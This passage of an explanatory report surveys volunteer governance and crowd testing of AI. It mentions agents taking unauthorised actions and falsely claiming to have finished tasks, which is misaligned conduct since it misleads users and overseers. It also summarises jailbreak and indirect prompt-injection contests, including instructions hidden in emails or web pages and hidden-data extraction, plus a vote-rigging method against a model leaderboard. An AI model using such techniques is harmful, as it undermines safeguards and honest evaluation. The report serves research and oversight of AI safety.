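- The people who monitor behaviour are members or answer to them.
- Penalties start small and increase for serious or repeated offences.
- Members have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
- Governments accept the group's right to make its own rules.
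- Larger systems consist of smaller groups nested within bigger ones.

The Croatian Wikipedia did not meet several of these conditions while the faction controlled it. Its administrators did not answer to other editors and blocked people freely, and critics could not get a fair hearing anywhere on the site. The XZ Utils project had nobody to monitor a maintainer.

Ostrom's communities are good evidence that people can govern themselves without an outside authority. They are weaker evidence against Freeman, because they had rules, sometimes written ones, and Freeman also wanted groups to make their own rules. The Busy Beaver Challenge is a better counterexample because it succeeded with very little formal structure. It had the narrow task that Freeman thought necessary, and its proof checker left little room for personal influence.

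Members of an informal group can also leave if they dislike its leaders, and programmers can take a copy of the code with them. The threat of leaving restrains leaders only if the group's users would follow. Many editors left the Croatian Wikipedia, and some people fed up with nationalism worked on the Serbo-Croatian edition. But search engines favoured the national editions, so most Croatian readers never saw the Serbo-Croatian one.

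### Rules that protect insiders

Researchers once cited Wikipedia as a good example of Ostrom's conditions, since editors wrote their own rules and could change them. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012), in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System*, found that this became less true as the site grew. The number of active editors on the English edition peaked at 56,400 in March 2007 and then began to fall.

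One possible reason was that later newcomers were worse. To check, Halfaker and colleagues sampled 100 new editors from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Raters judged whether each person's first edits were a sincere attempt to help, without seeing the dates of the edits. The share of sincere newcomers fell from 92.2% in early 2005 to 79.8% in early 2006, but then stayed roughly level.

Wikipedia treated these sincere newcomers increasingly harshly. Between early 2006 and early 2007, the share who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. Reverted newcomers had about 39% lower odds of staying, after Halfaker and colleagues controlled for the year, the number of edits and several other differences. Some of them may also have been less able editors, since "sincere" covered both valuable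 edits and well-meant mistakes.

Software made rejection faster and less personal. When newcomers tried to discuss a revert on an article's talk page, editors who had reverted them by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Editors who used Huggle, a program for judging edits as quickly as possible, replied only 7% of the time on average.

The rules became harder to change. Editors adopted 12% of proposed policies in 2005 and about 7% in 2006, and the rate stayed near that level while the number of proposals fell. Newer editors were also more likely than established ones to have their changes to the rules reverted. This may be because a mature set of rules needs fewer changes and newcomers suggest worse ones, but early editors still had more say over the rules that later editors had to follow.

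Community Data Science Collective's *Revisiting the ‘Rise and Decline’* (2018) reports a pattern similar to Wikipedia's in 769 large Wikia wikis. These wikis declined at similar ages but in different years, so the arrival of Facebook or smartphones probably wasn't the cause. They had too few bots for the study to test whether software made the decline worse.

A community may not notice what it loses by keeping people out. Benjamin Mako Hill's team studied a fan site whose manager was proud of its new defences against bad contributions. Joseph (2025) reports in *The Challenge of Peer-Produced Websites* that the defences had stopped more than 70% of the bad material, but that good material had also fallen by 20 to 40% without anyone on the site knowing. The loss is not always so large. Tran found only moderate effects when Wikipedia editions held back some edits for approval.

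Freeman's argument supports restrictions on administrators, like the Serbian Wikipedia's rules, much better than it supports restrictions on contributors, like the fan site's defences.

### What this predicts for volunteer AI testers

Suppose a few hundred volunteers test chatbots together in an online chat, with no officers or written procedures. Freeman would predict that a few friends with plenty of free time will end up deciding which reports are serious. Journalists will quote whoever is most visible, and AI companies will contact the members they already know. If other testers think this circle ignores harms in languages its members don't speak, they will have nobody to appeal to. An organised political faction could also join and change what the group counts as a harmful answer.

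The XZ Utils case suggests a slower danger, in which an exhausted founder might let a helpful newcomer take over sorting reports. The newcomer could then bury some of them, or collect still-unblocked methods of getting weapon-making instructions from AI models.

Ostrom's work gives reasons to be more hopeful. It suggests that the group could manage without outside supervision if its members can change its rules, watch the people who sort reports, and settle disputes easily. It also suggests that the group might divide into smaller teams that make most of their own decisions, such as one for medical advice in Tamil. A team whose reports are easy to reproduce may need very few rules.

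Halfaker and colleagues' results suggest that strict entry rules could do as much damage as a clique. A nurse whose first report is automatically rejected may never send another, and the group would miss whatever the nurse would have found. Rules written by the first members, probably programmers, could also make it hard for later arrivals to get other kinds of harm taken seriously.

A real group could find out which of these problems it has by counting how many people decide on reports as membership grows, how many sincere newcomers return after a rejection, and how often anyone overrules a founder. Freeman would expect an informal group to struggle even to collect these counts, because nobody would have written down who made the decisions.

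## What have volunteers found by testing AI systems?

People started testing chatbots together before anyone organised them. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, users posted many screenshots on Twitter and Reddit of "jailbreaks", in which they got the model to break its rules. Companies, governments and non-profit groups have since run public contests, often with prizes. Volunteers have found thousands of real failures, but it has been much harder to work out how often other people run into them.

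### Testing for fun

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) reports 28 interviews with early testers, held in December 2022 and January 2023. The group included professors, a game designer, an artist, and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm. Some worked on professional red teams, but most tested models in their own time. The researchers began with the people who posted most and asked them for more names, so they mainly heard from enthusiasts. Twenty-four of the 28 were men. The researchers approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to talk.

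Most of the testers tried to break AI systems out of curiosity or for enjoyment. One said, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Others wanted attention online or a job in the field, and some were worried about where the technology was heading. One hoped to show the public that OpenAI's chief executive did not have his models under control. Most spent between 15 minutes and an afternoon on each attempt. These mixed motives and short attempts fit Benkler's account of peer production, in which people can contribute for almost any reason if the tasks are small enough.

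The testers borrowed freely from each other on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, and were careful about credit. One blogger who posted a collection of jailbreaks insisted that most of them were other people's work. One tester estimated that the active core on Twitter was a dozen people at most, who shared ideas in group chats. Freeman thought a group of about that size could manage without formal structure. Professional red-teamers also collected methods from Twitter.

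They were much worse at keeping records. Most had no organised way of storing their prompts or the model's replies, though many felt they should have one. What the community knew was scattered across the internet in screenshots. Companies also kept changing their models, so a prompt that worked one day might fail the next. Someone who could not reproduce a result could not tell whether the original tester had made it up, been lucky, or found a fault the company had since fixed.

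The testers also disagreed about which failures mattered. Several doubted that offensive language, which got most of the press coverage, was the most harmful thing a chatbot could produce. Inie and colleagues point out that a person who spends twenty messages goading a model into saying something toxic is unlikely to be shocked by the result, whereas a leak of private information remains a serious risk even if it takes that much effort to produce.

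### Faults that ordinary users notice

People who were not trying to break anything found some of the best-known faults in AI systems. In September 2020 Colin Madland, who worked at a Canadian university, posted pictures on Twitter of a video-call program that kept erasing a Black colleague's head. Twitter used software to crop large pictures for its previews, and the preview of Madland's post showed only Madland, who is white. Other users then uploaded pictures with a white face at one end and a Black face at the other, and reported that the software usually chose the white one.

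Twitter tested this on many more photographs than its users had posted, and reported in May 2021 that the software favoured white people by 4% and women by 8% compared with equal treatment. The users were right about the direction of the racial bias, but the most widely shared examples made it look much stronger than it was. Twitter largely stopped cropping pictures automatically and published the code.

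That summer Twitter held a contest for people who could find further biases in the software. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes this and several other attempts by technology companies to involve outsiders. The first prize of $3,500 went to Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student, who used computer-generated faces to show that the software gave higher scores to people who looked young, slim and light-skinned. Because Twitter had published the code, he could alter a face gradually and see how its score changed, which nobody could have done by posting photographs and looking at the previews.

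WeAudit, a website for testing image generators, is meant to make this kind of work more systematic. Users try prompts, inspect the images, write reports, and discuss and verify each other's findings. Park and colleagues, several of whom helped build the site, report that users found subtle failures during a study of several weeks and that AI developers said they could act on the reports. This is encouraging, but fixes to the products would be stronger evidence than developers' interest in the reports.

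Adversarial Nibbler, an open contest that began in 2023, asked volunteers to find harmless-sounding prompts that led image generators to produce violent, sexual or bigoted pictures. In 2024 the organisers reported that automated safety checks had passed as safe 14% of the images that people considered harmful.

### Two thousand people in Las Vegas

In August 2023 the AI Village, a volunteer group at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, worked with two non-profit partners to run what was then the largest public red-teaming event. Over two and a half days, 2,244 people tested eight companies' chatbots without knowing which company had made each one. They worked in 50-minute sessions and could choose from 21 challenges, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number or invent a law.

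The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of them as successes, and judges accepted 2,702. The confirmation rate, the share of submitted reports that turn out to be real flaws of the kind sought, was therefore 42%. The slides give 45.39%, which doesn't match their own totals.

Success varied greatly by subject. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that 76% of submissions about faulty maths succeeded, compared with 61% for invented geography, 45% for false legal information and 20% for getting a chatbot to excuse human rights violations. People normally submitted a conversation only when they thought they had succeeded, so these rates do not measure how often the chatbots of 2023 made such errors.

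The most useful finding was that chatbots often accepted a false assumption in a question and added to it, which is a problem even for people who aren't trying to attack the system. One contestant asked how Qatar's position as the biggest iron producer affected the world economy, and a chatbot described Qatar's large reserves of high-quality ore, though Qatar is not a significant producer. Rumman Chowdhury, one of the organisers, argued that companies should perhaps worry less about elaborate tricks and more about chatbots confirming users' false beliefs.

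Participants also brought knowledge that a company's own testers might lack. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* reports that Carlos Moreno, who led an arts organisation in Tulsa, asked a chatbot about William H. Murray, an important figure in early Oklahoma history. The chatbot praised Murray's supposed support for Native Americans and left out his part in passing racist laws. Andreas Haupt, a doctoral student from Germany, found that the models were more likely to state falsehoods confidently in German than in English.

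The judges did not always agree on what they were looking for. One challenge was to make a model say that some people are less valuable than others, and a participant got one to say that doctors are worth more than other professions. Some judges thought this was only a remark about the usefulness of the job. Chowdhury disagreed, because who gets to be a doctor is not random. When birdwatchers on a records committee disagree, they read one another's reasons and vote again, but this was hardly practical with thousands of submissions in a weekend.

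Readers could learn little about individual products from the results. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others added extra layers of protection, according to the organisers' summary reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The published conversations do not identify the company. CyberScoop had reported that comparisons between the companies would probably be off limits.

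The AI Village later reported in *Generative Red Team 3* that its own 2023 contest got more people involved but did not uncover any unknown flaws or reveal how to improve the models.

### One model and its documentation

The next event, in August 2024, was "less flashy and more procedural", according to *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. All participants tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a separate program meant to block harmful requests and replies. They judged the results against OLMo's model card, a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it works. The organisers had deliberately made the card's claims too ambitious, so participants had plenty to disprove.

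*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people produced 200 flaw reports and won $7,400 of the $10,000 available. Each report had to describe an undesirable behaviour in enough detail for others to reproduce it. A panel, mostly from the Allen Institute and its safety partner, considered whether each flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the model card. Some members of the panel also co-wrote the paper.

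To establish a flaw, a participant had to show that the model failed systematically. A single bad reply was not enough, because every language model fails occasionally. McGregor and colleagues give the example of lawyers who filed court documents citing cases that chatbots had invented. Each invented case is an error, but it could come from a known and accepted error rate or from a deeper problem that users should hear about.

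Most of the hackers were not used to demonstrating systematic failures. The panel sent most reports back at the first stage, usually because they showed a known kind of failure only once. One security engineer grew frustrated when the panel kept rejecting his single jailbreaks. The panel then added $50 prizes for interesting single failures alongside the $500 prizes for systematic ones. The smaller prizes kept him and others going, but people could produce jailbreaks so quickly that the panel stopped paying for them at the end of the first day. This annoyed the engineer again, but after several conversations with the panel he learned to show a general pattern. He finished with $2,350, nearly a third of all the money paid out.

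Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the model card seemed to allow using OLMo for legal advice. The model gave such advice readily, and some of it was wrong or made up. The Allen Institute changed the card during the event to rule this out. McGregor and colleagues say the change makes similar harm much less likely among responsible users, which seems optimistic, since it depends on people reading the card. Another Institute document already ruled out legal advice, but the participants had not seen it.

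The event's software recorded every prompt and reply, so nobody could hide the attempts in which the model had behaved well. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their own data. While processing reports, the panel also discovered that the organisers had connected the blocking program in a more permissive way than expected. This made jailbreaks easier, so many of the reports were partly about how the event had set up the system.

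Checking the reports took a lot of work. McGregor and colleagues compare checking each one to a small peer review, and the panel had to triage the reports, sorting them by validity and severity. It did quick checks first and read closely only the reports that passed. Volunteers helped participants improve their reports, and the panel consulted legal and other specialists. Participants submitted nearly three conversations each in 2023, and two reports for every five people in 2024. Benkler's account left open how much effort it takes to combine volunteers' work, and here a roomful of experts needed two days to deal with 200 reports about one model.

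The AI Village was happier with this event and said participants had found new kinds of failure. It also learned that some of the tests behind the model card were faulty and could give false assurance, so it planned a third event where people would win money for finding errors in the tests.

### Testing in other languages

In September and October 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the non-profit group Humane Intelligence held an online exercise open to any adult living in the United States. It was part of a NIST pilot called ARIA, and 457 people enrolled. Participants tried to make a meal planner give harmful advice, a travel assistant get facts wrong, and a film and television guide give away plots. The organisers chose red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held at a security conference that October. *Ask What Your Country Can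 Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) argues that such exercises produce meaningful results and can work in many countries. But it gives no count of the failures in either exercise, so it is better evidence that governments can recruit volunteers than that the volunteers found much.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published far more detail about the exercise it held with Humane Intelligence in late 2024. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) covers stereotypes in nine Asian countries. Before the testing, 54 specialists in subjects such as linguistics and sociology held workshops to decide which biases mattered most in each country. They added caste to the list for India and physical appearance for South Korea. IMDA also trained the judges and gave them a written guide to borderline cases. This was a more careful attempt to set a shared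 standard of evidence than the one at DEF CON in 2023.

The specialists then tested four models for half a day, in English and in their own languages. They flagged 2,209 replies, of which the judges accepted 1,335. In December, 308 people from seven countries took part online and flagged 3,104 replies, of which the judges accepted 1,887. The judges accepted almost the same share from each group, 60% from the specialists and 61% from the online volunteers. The online volunteers averaged only six accepted replies each, compared with 25 for the specialists, but they could log in whenever they liked over twelve days and may have spent much less time testing.

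Of the specialists' accepted replies, 69% were in regional languages and 31% in English. IMDA suggests that the models' safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledges that the testers' language skills affected the result. The percentages would also depend on how many prompts the testers wrote in each language.

A second exercise in January 2026 is more informative on this point because it used the same seven challenges in English and in each country's language. More than 80 people, nominated by institutes in 14 countries, tried to extract hidden information from simulated AI applications (IMDA, 2026). IMDA sorted their methods into four groups. Three groups succeeded more often in the regional languages, in one case 53% of the time compared with 22% in English, and the fourth worked better in English. Vietnamese testers quickly solved the easy challenges in their own language, but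 Vietnamese prompts did not work comparably well on applications set up in other regional languages, such as Malay. A company therefore cannot assume that a model that is safe in English, or even in one Asian language, is safe in another.

### Prizes for breaking agents

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs the largest contests. In March and April 2025 it invited people to attack AI agents, models that can use tools for tasks such as sending emails or buying goods. The agents worked in 44 simulated settings under rules such as not showing one patient another's records. According to Gray Swan, software judged the attempts and the UK AI Security Institute reviewed appeals by hand.

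In a contest for a share of $171,800, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break 22 AI models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that more than 62,000 attempts succeeded and that contestants broke every model. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Attacks that worked on one model often worked on others, so a volunteer's discovery could be useful to several companies. Gray Swan turned 4,700 of the attacks into a test it could run on new models, including some not in the contest.

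*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Gray Swan contest with 464 participants, 13 models and $40,000 in prizes. This time the attackers had to hide instructions in material an agent would read, such as an email or a web page, and usually had to keep the user from noticing anything wrong. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

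Participants broke the models at a steady rate throughout the contest, so they had evidently not run out of ways to do it when the contest ended. A few skilled people had a disproportionate effect on the results.

Gray Swan gave each participating company the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full set to British and American government institutes. It published only 95 attacks, all of which worked on Qwen, an open-weight Chinese model, and failed on every closed model. This is a sensible way to avoid helping criminals, but it lets other volunteers check only a tiny part of the evidence.

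### How often does a failure happen?

A contest can prove that a failure exists, but it cannot reveal how often users meet it. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous reply in one ordinary conversation out of every 100,000. In 1.8 million such conversations, testers would expect to see it 18 times. The chance of missing it completely would be

(1 − 1/100,000)^1,800,000 ≈ e^(−18),

or about one in 66 million. Yet someone who had ten conversations a day would come across it about once in 27 years. If the chatbot had 100 million users like that, it would give the dangerous reply 10,000 times a day. The failure is almost certain to turn up in a large enough test, very rare for any one user, and a daily problem for the company.

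The link is even weaker because real contestants don't have ordinary conversations. They look for trouble, repeat what works, and stop to report it. In Gray Swan's later contest, they could read the whole conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly what action they had to cause, advantages a criminal usually would not have. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to attacks of this kind, not a measure of how often real attacks happen. "Upper bound" is a little too strong, since a better attacker might have succeeded more often.

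The success rate also depends on what the organisers count. Participants in that contest could try an attack as often as they liked before asking for a judgement. Their 8,648 successes amount to 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts, or 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. The second figure is the confirmation rate, which differs widely between events:

| Event | People | Submitted | Confirmed | Confirmation rate |
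|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | 6,384 | 2,702 | 42% |
| Singapore 2024, in person | 54 | 2,209 | 1,335 | 60% |
| Singapore 2024, online | 308 | 3,104 | 1,887 | 61% |
| Gray Swan, later contest | 464 | 67,634 | 8,648 | 13% |

The events set different tasks, and some made it much easier than others to submit a doubtful result, so this table does not show that Singapore's models were the least safe or that Gray Swan's contestants were the least competent.

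IMDA's 2024 data don't support its claim that cultural bias is "not uncommon" in everyday use. IMDA asked participants to write as ordinary users would, and 86% of the specialists' successes needed only one prompt. But the participants were looking for bias, and the scoring rules encouraged single prompts. The exercise showed that ordinary-sounding questions can produce biased answers. Measuring how often they do would require a random sample of real users' questions, which usually only the company that runs the AI system has.

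Volunteers can measure how often a system fails on a particular kind of question. If a nurse asked a chatbot 200 typical questions about drug doses and got 12 dangerous answers, the failure rate for such questions would be 6%. That rate wouldn't show how many users ask about doses, but it would be much more informative than a screenshot of the worst answer. The systematic reports that the DEF CON panel demanded in 2024 were a step toward this kind of measurement.

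### "Security theater"

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) argue in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* that presenting red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without making them much safer. They reviewed the research literature and six exercises, and found no agreement on what red-teaming is, what it should look for or what to do with the results. Organisers had published examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six exercises.

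Feffer and colleagues also found that crowds with little time tend to test for risks where success is easy, so harder ones may go untested. The 2023 DEF CON figures fit this quite well. Participants held 2,350 conversations about the hidden credit card number and 1,668 about bad maths, but only 414 about differences between languages and 275 about false information on citizens' rights. Some of this difference may reflect what hackers find entertaining.

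The criticism applies less directly to volunteers than to companies, because five of the six exercises were companies' own and DEF CON was the only public event. Feffer and colleagues accept that red-teaming can be valuable and that companies may do more of it than they disclose. They object mainly to the use of such a vague idea to satisfy regulators.

Kennedy and colleagues cite Feffer and colleagues and agree that red-teaming "is not a silver bullet". They say their exercises were meant to answer two other criticisms. One is that company teams are too uniform and too attached to their own categories of harm to cover everything users might encounter. The other is that general lists of harms don't fit particular countries and cultures. Singapore's workshops are a good response to both, but they don't address the complaints that crowds drift towards easy targets and that nobody has to act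 on what crowds find.

The AI Village's changes come closer to answering those complaints, though it did not present them as a reply. From 2024, it asked for evidence of systematic flaws and judged submissions against a written standard. The developer sat on the panel and changed its documentation on the spot. Gray Swan's reusable tests are another practical result. Outsiders still rarely learn whether a company has fixed what volunteers found. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* asked OpenAI to be more open about this after one of its contests.

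### Are there fewer people who can do it?

Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, thinks the number of people both able and willing to red-team leading models has fallen. When the company opened its contest site in September 2024, most targets were chatbots, and clever participants could usually break even the best-protected ones within about a day. The top performer was a lawyer from Melbourne. Fredrikson told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that companies have since made their models much harder to break and that attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

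The attendance figures are inconclusive. Turnout fell from almost 2,000 in the 2025 contest to 464 in the later one, but the prize money fell by about the same proportion, so both contests drew roughly 12 people per $1,000. Membership of Gray Swan's online community has held at around 15,000, although Fredrikson said it would be shrinking if the company had not worked hard to keep people interested. Joining a chat server takes much less commitment than spending a weekend on a difficult agent.

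In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched the site with its largest contest so far, offering $300,000. It added exercises for beginners, training certificates and invitations to real testing work for the best performers. Fredrikson believes that an undergraduate with no technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. His company needs recruits, so he has a commercial reason to say this, but the Melbourne lawyer is at least one example.

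AI tools may also make this kind of testing easier. Park and colleagues had 71 people test a shopping assistant with and without help from AI agents. The agents suggested things to try, pointed out possible failures and drafted reports. With their help, the average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and people tried a wider range of attacks. But people often accepted the AI's assessments and drafts with little change, so their reports partly reflected the AI's judgement rather than their own.

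Some kinds of testing are much harder than others. Breaking a well-defended agent is becoming specialist work, and people who did it for fun in 2022 may not enjoy having to spend hours setting up a simulated office before they can start. But many people already know enough to notice when a chatbot misdescribes a local politician or gives bad advice in Khmer. Most of them have never entered a hacking contest, and a prize for breaking agents is unlikely to attract them.

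## Can public votes and contributed questions measure AI models reliably?

Volunteers can also help measure how good AI models are without trying to break them. Some vote for the answers they prefer, which anyone can do, and others write difficult questions with known answers, which usually takes an expert.

### From votes to ratings

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing chatbots, in April 2023. The site later changed its name to LMArena and, in January 2026, to Arena. A visitor types any question, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one answer, a tie or "both are bad". The visitor sees the models' names only after voting. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get so many people to apply one marking scheme. By January 2024 about 90,000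 people had cast 240,000 votes.

The site turns these votes into a rating, R, for each model. The ratings predict how often model A will beat model B:

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If model A is rated 100 points above model B, its predicted chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%. Only the gap matters, so a model rated 1,300 has the same chance against one rated 1,200 as a model rated 1,100 has against one rated 1,000.

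At first the site used the Elo system from chess, which adjusts two players' ratings after each game. Chiang and colleagues replaced it with the Bradley–Terry method, which finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. This lets the site compare models that have never been paired. If A is 100 points above B and B is 100 points above C, A should beat C 76% of the time. But the method assumes that one scale can describe everybody's preferences. If people like one model's poems and another's code, the ranking depends partly on how many of them ask for poems.

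Small differences between models take a lot of votes to establish. If people have no real preference between two models, one model's share of n votes will fall within 0.98/√n of one half 95% of the time. For a 52% share to lie outside that range, 0.98/√n must be below 0.02, so n must exceed 49², or about 2,400.

| A's share of votes | Gap in rating | Votes needed to rule out a tie |
|---|---|---|
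| 52% | 14 points | about 2,400 |
| 55% | 35 points | about 380 |
| 64% | 100 points | about 50 |

If voters prefer one model to another 52% of the time, even 2,400 votes would reveal that preference only about half the time, because the observed share varies by chance. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 4,900 votes. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allows a model to join the ranking after 1,000 votes, though it usually has more. With 1,000 votes, the margin of error is roughly ±20 rating points, so a difference of a few places in the ranking may be due to chance.

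### What voters reward

More votes cannot remove a bias that most voters share, as Galaxy Zoo showed. Chatbot Arena's voters tended to favour long, neatly formatted answers. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang added terms for length and formatting to the rating formula to estimate how much an answer gained from its appearance. The ranking changed, which helped explain why OpenAI's small GPT-4o mini had done so well and Anthropic's Claude so badly. In 2025 Arena made a similar correction for emoji and positive tone.

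These corrections may remove some real quality along with the style, because a long answer may be more complete and a friendly one more helpful. Arena acknowledges that votes alone cannot separate style from quality.

Voters may also miss or forgive mistakes. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that answers with factual errors were rated higher than answers that were too short or had grammatical errors. Asking about accuracy separately from other qualities made AI judges noticeably better at assessing it, but did not noticeably improve the crowd's judgments.

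Companies can take advantage of what voters like. In April 2025 Meta's new Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, but the version on the site was not the one Meta had released to the public. The site's operators said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised this version "to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The public version later came 32nd.

Voters' standards also rise over time. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. That share also rose among votes from the same internet address, so newcomers were not the only cause. People may have asked harder questions, but the rise persisted when they controlled for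 difficulty and looked only at easy English prompts.

The better model's share of the remaining votes showed no trend in 2024, which supports Chiang and colleagues' decision to rely on comparisons. Asking volunteers whether a chatbot's answer is acceptable is less reliable, because the same answer might pass one year and fail the next. Chen and colleagues removed most of this drift by measuring how verdicts on other unchanged models had shifted in the same month.

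### Dishonest votes

A company could also pay people to vote for its model, or use fake accounts like those that threaten Community Notes. The site hides the models' names, but an attacker can train a program to recognise a model's writing. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested such an attack on a copy of the ranking built from about 1.7 million past votes.

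The obvious way to raise a model's ranking is to vote for it whenever it appears. With more than 190 models on the site, it would appear in only about 1% of comparisons, and moving it up one place could take over 10,000 attempts.

Min and colleagues found a method that needs far fewer votes. Because the software calculates all the ratings together, a vote between two other models can help the favoured one. If a rival is just ahead, for example, the attacker can vote against the rival whenever it appears. By choosing every vote in this way, an attacker could improve a model's rank with only hundreds of votes. In one longer simulation, Microsoft's Phi-3-small rose 15 places, compared with one place under ordinary voting.

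Min and colleagues did not try this attack on the live site, where other defences might have stopped it. They warned the operators in September 2024. Hundreds of votes are enough only when models have nearly equal ratings, so the attack works better for reordering similar models than for making a poor one look excellent.

The operators already had a test for suspicious voters, which compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists several later defences. In July 2025 the site strengthened two filters. The filter for repeated prompts removes about 10% of votes. The other targets conversations in which the user tries to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. In September the site began to discard votes from people with statistically abnormal voting patterns.

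The identity filter would not catch an attacker who recognises models from their answers to ordinary questions. The filter for abnormal voters might, but the attacker could hide by voting honestly most of the time, though having to do so would make the attack slower and more expensive.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Companies could also improve their scores without breaking any rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the site let companies test many unreleased versions of a model under false names and publish only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 such versions on the main site in the month before it launched Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site. They began the study after noticing that their model appeared less often than those of larger companies.

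Choosing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions of the model are identical. A margin of error of 20 points corresponds to a typical chance error (a standard deviation) of about 10. On average, the higher of two such scores would be about 6 points too high, and the highest of 27 about 20 points too high. A 20-point lead means winning 53% of comparisons, so luck could change the order of closely matched models but not much more.

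Singh and colleagues tested whether this happened in practice by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error for the two identical models overlapped, so their scores were no evidence of a real difference. This is true, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that could hide the lower score would still benefit from the luck that produced the higher one.

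LMArena had a stronger case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated private testing and put the gain at about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. LMArena replied that the result depended on how much variation between versions the researchers had assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink as new votes arrived.

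LMArena also argued that it is good to help a company find its best model. When versions really differ, the chosen one may deserve its higher score. But "best" here means the version that the site's voters like most, and the company may not release that version, as happened with Llama 4.

Private testing also gives companies data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together received 30%. Adding the site's data to a model's training raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed questions, so the gain on the real site might differ.

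The dispute led to some changes. LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly, after Singh and colleagues found that it had effectively withdrawn 205 models but officially listed only 47. Since September 2025, models tested on the site before release have carried a "preliminary" label until they collect enough new votes. This removes much of the effect of luck, because a company cannot choose a version based on votes that have not been cast yet. A company that offers a model on the site before its public launch must also confirm in writing that it will release the same model.

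Singh and colleagues mainly asked the site to publish every score and set a public limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time. Willison complained that the operators' first reply ignored this point. The April 2026 policy still allows companies to test several versions and withdraw them, with no limit except the site's capacity. If readers could see that a company had tried 27 versions, they could at least take that into account when judging its score.

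Arena has also begun to measure more than preferences. In June 2026 it started ranking AI agents partly by what happens while people use them, such as whether users download the files an agent makes or have to correct it. One early score measured whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so an agent that made no mistakes earned nothing. Arena changed the formula in September. In October it added an index of failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. A person who only compares two answers could easily miss these failures.

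### Humanity's Last Exam

A model's charm should not raise its score on a test with known answers. The non-profit Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published one such test, Humanity's Last Exam, in early 2025. It contains 2,500 questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics. The organisers offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. They also offered co-authorship of the paper to everyone whose question they accepted.

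Contributors first had to show that leading AI models could not answer their questions. They made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers with graduate degrees. But the organisers told reviewers that they did not have to check the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes, and few people can verify a research-level chemistry answer in that time.

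The exam was meant to measure the limits of expert knowledge, but in July 2025 FutureHouse, a non-profit research group, estimated that about 30% of its chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong, because published research contradicted them. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, but scientists have made only a handful of atoms of this artificial element, and it may not be a gas. The organisers commissioned their own review, in which experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers in chemistry, biology and health.

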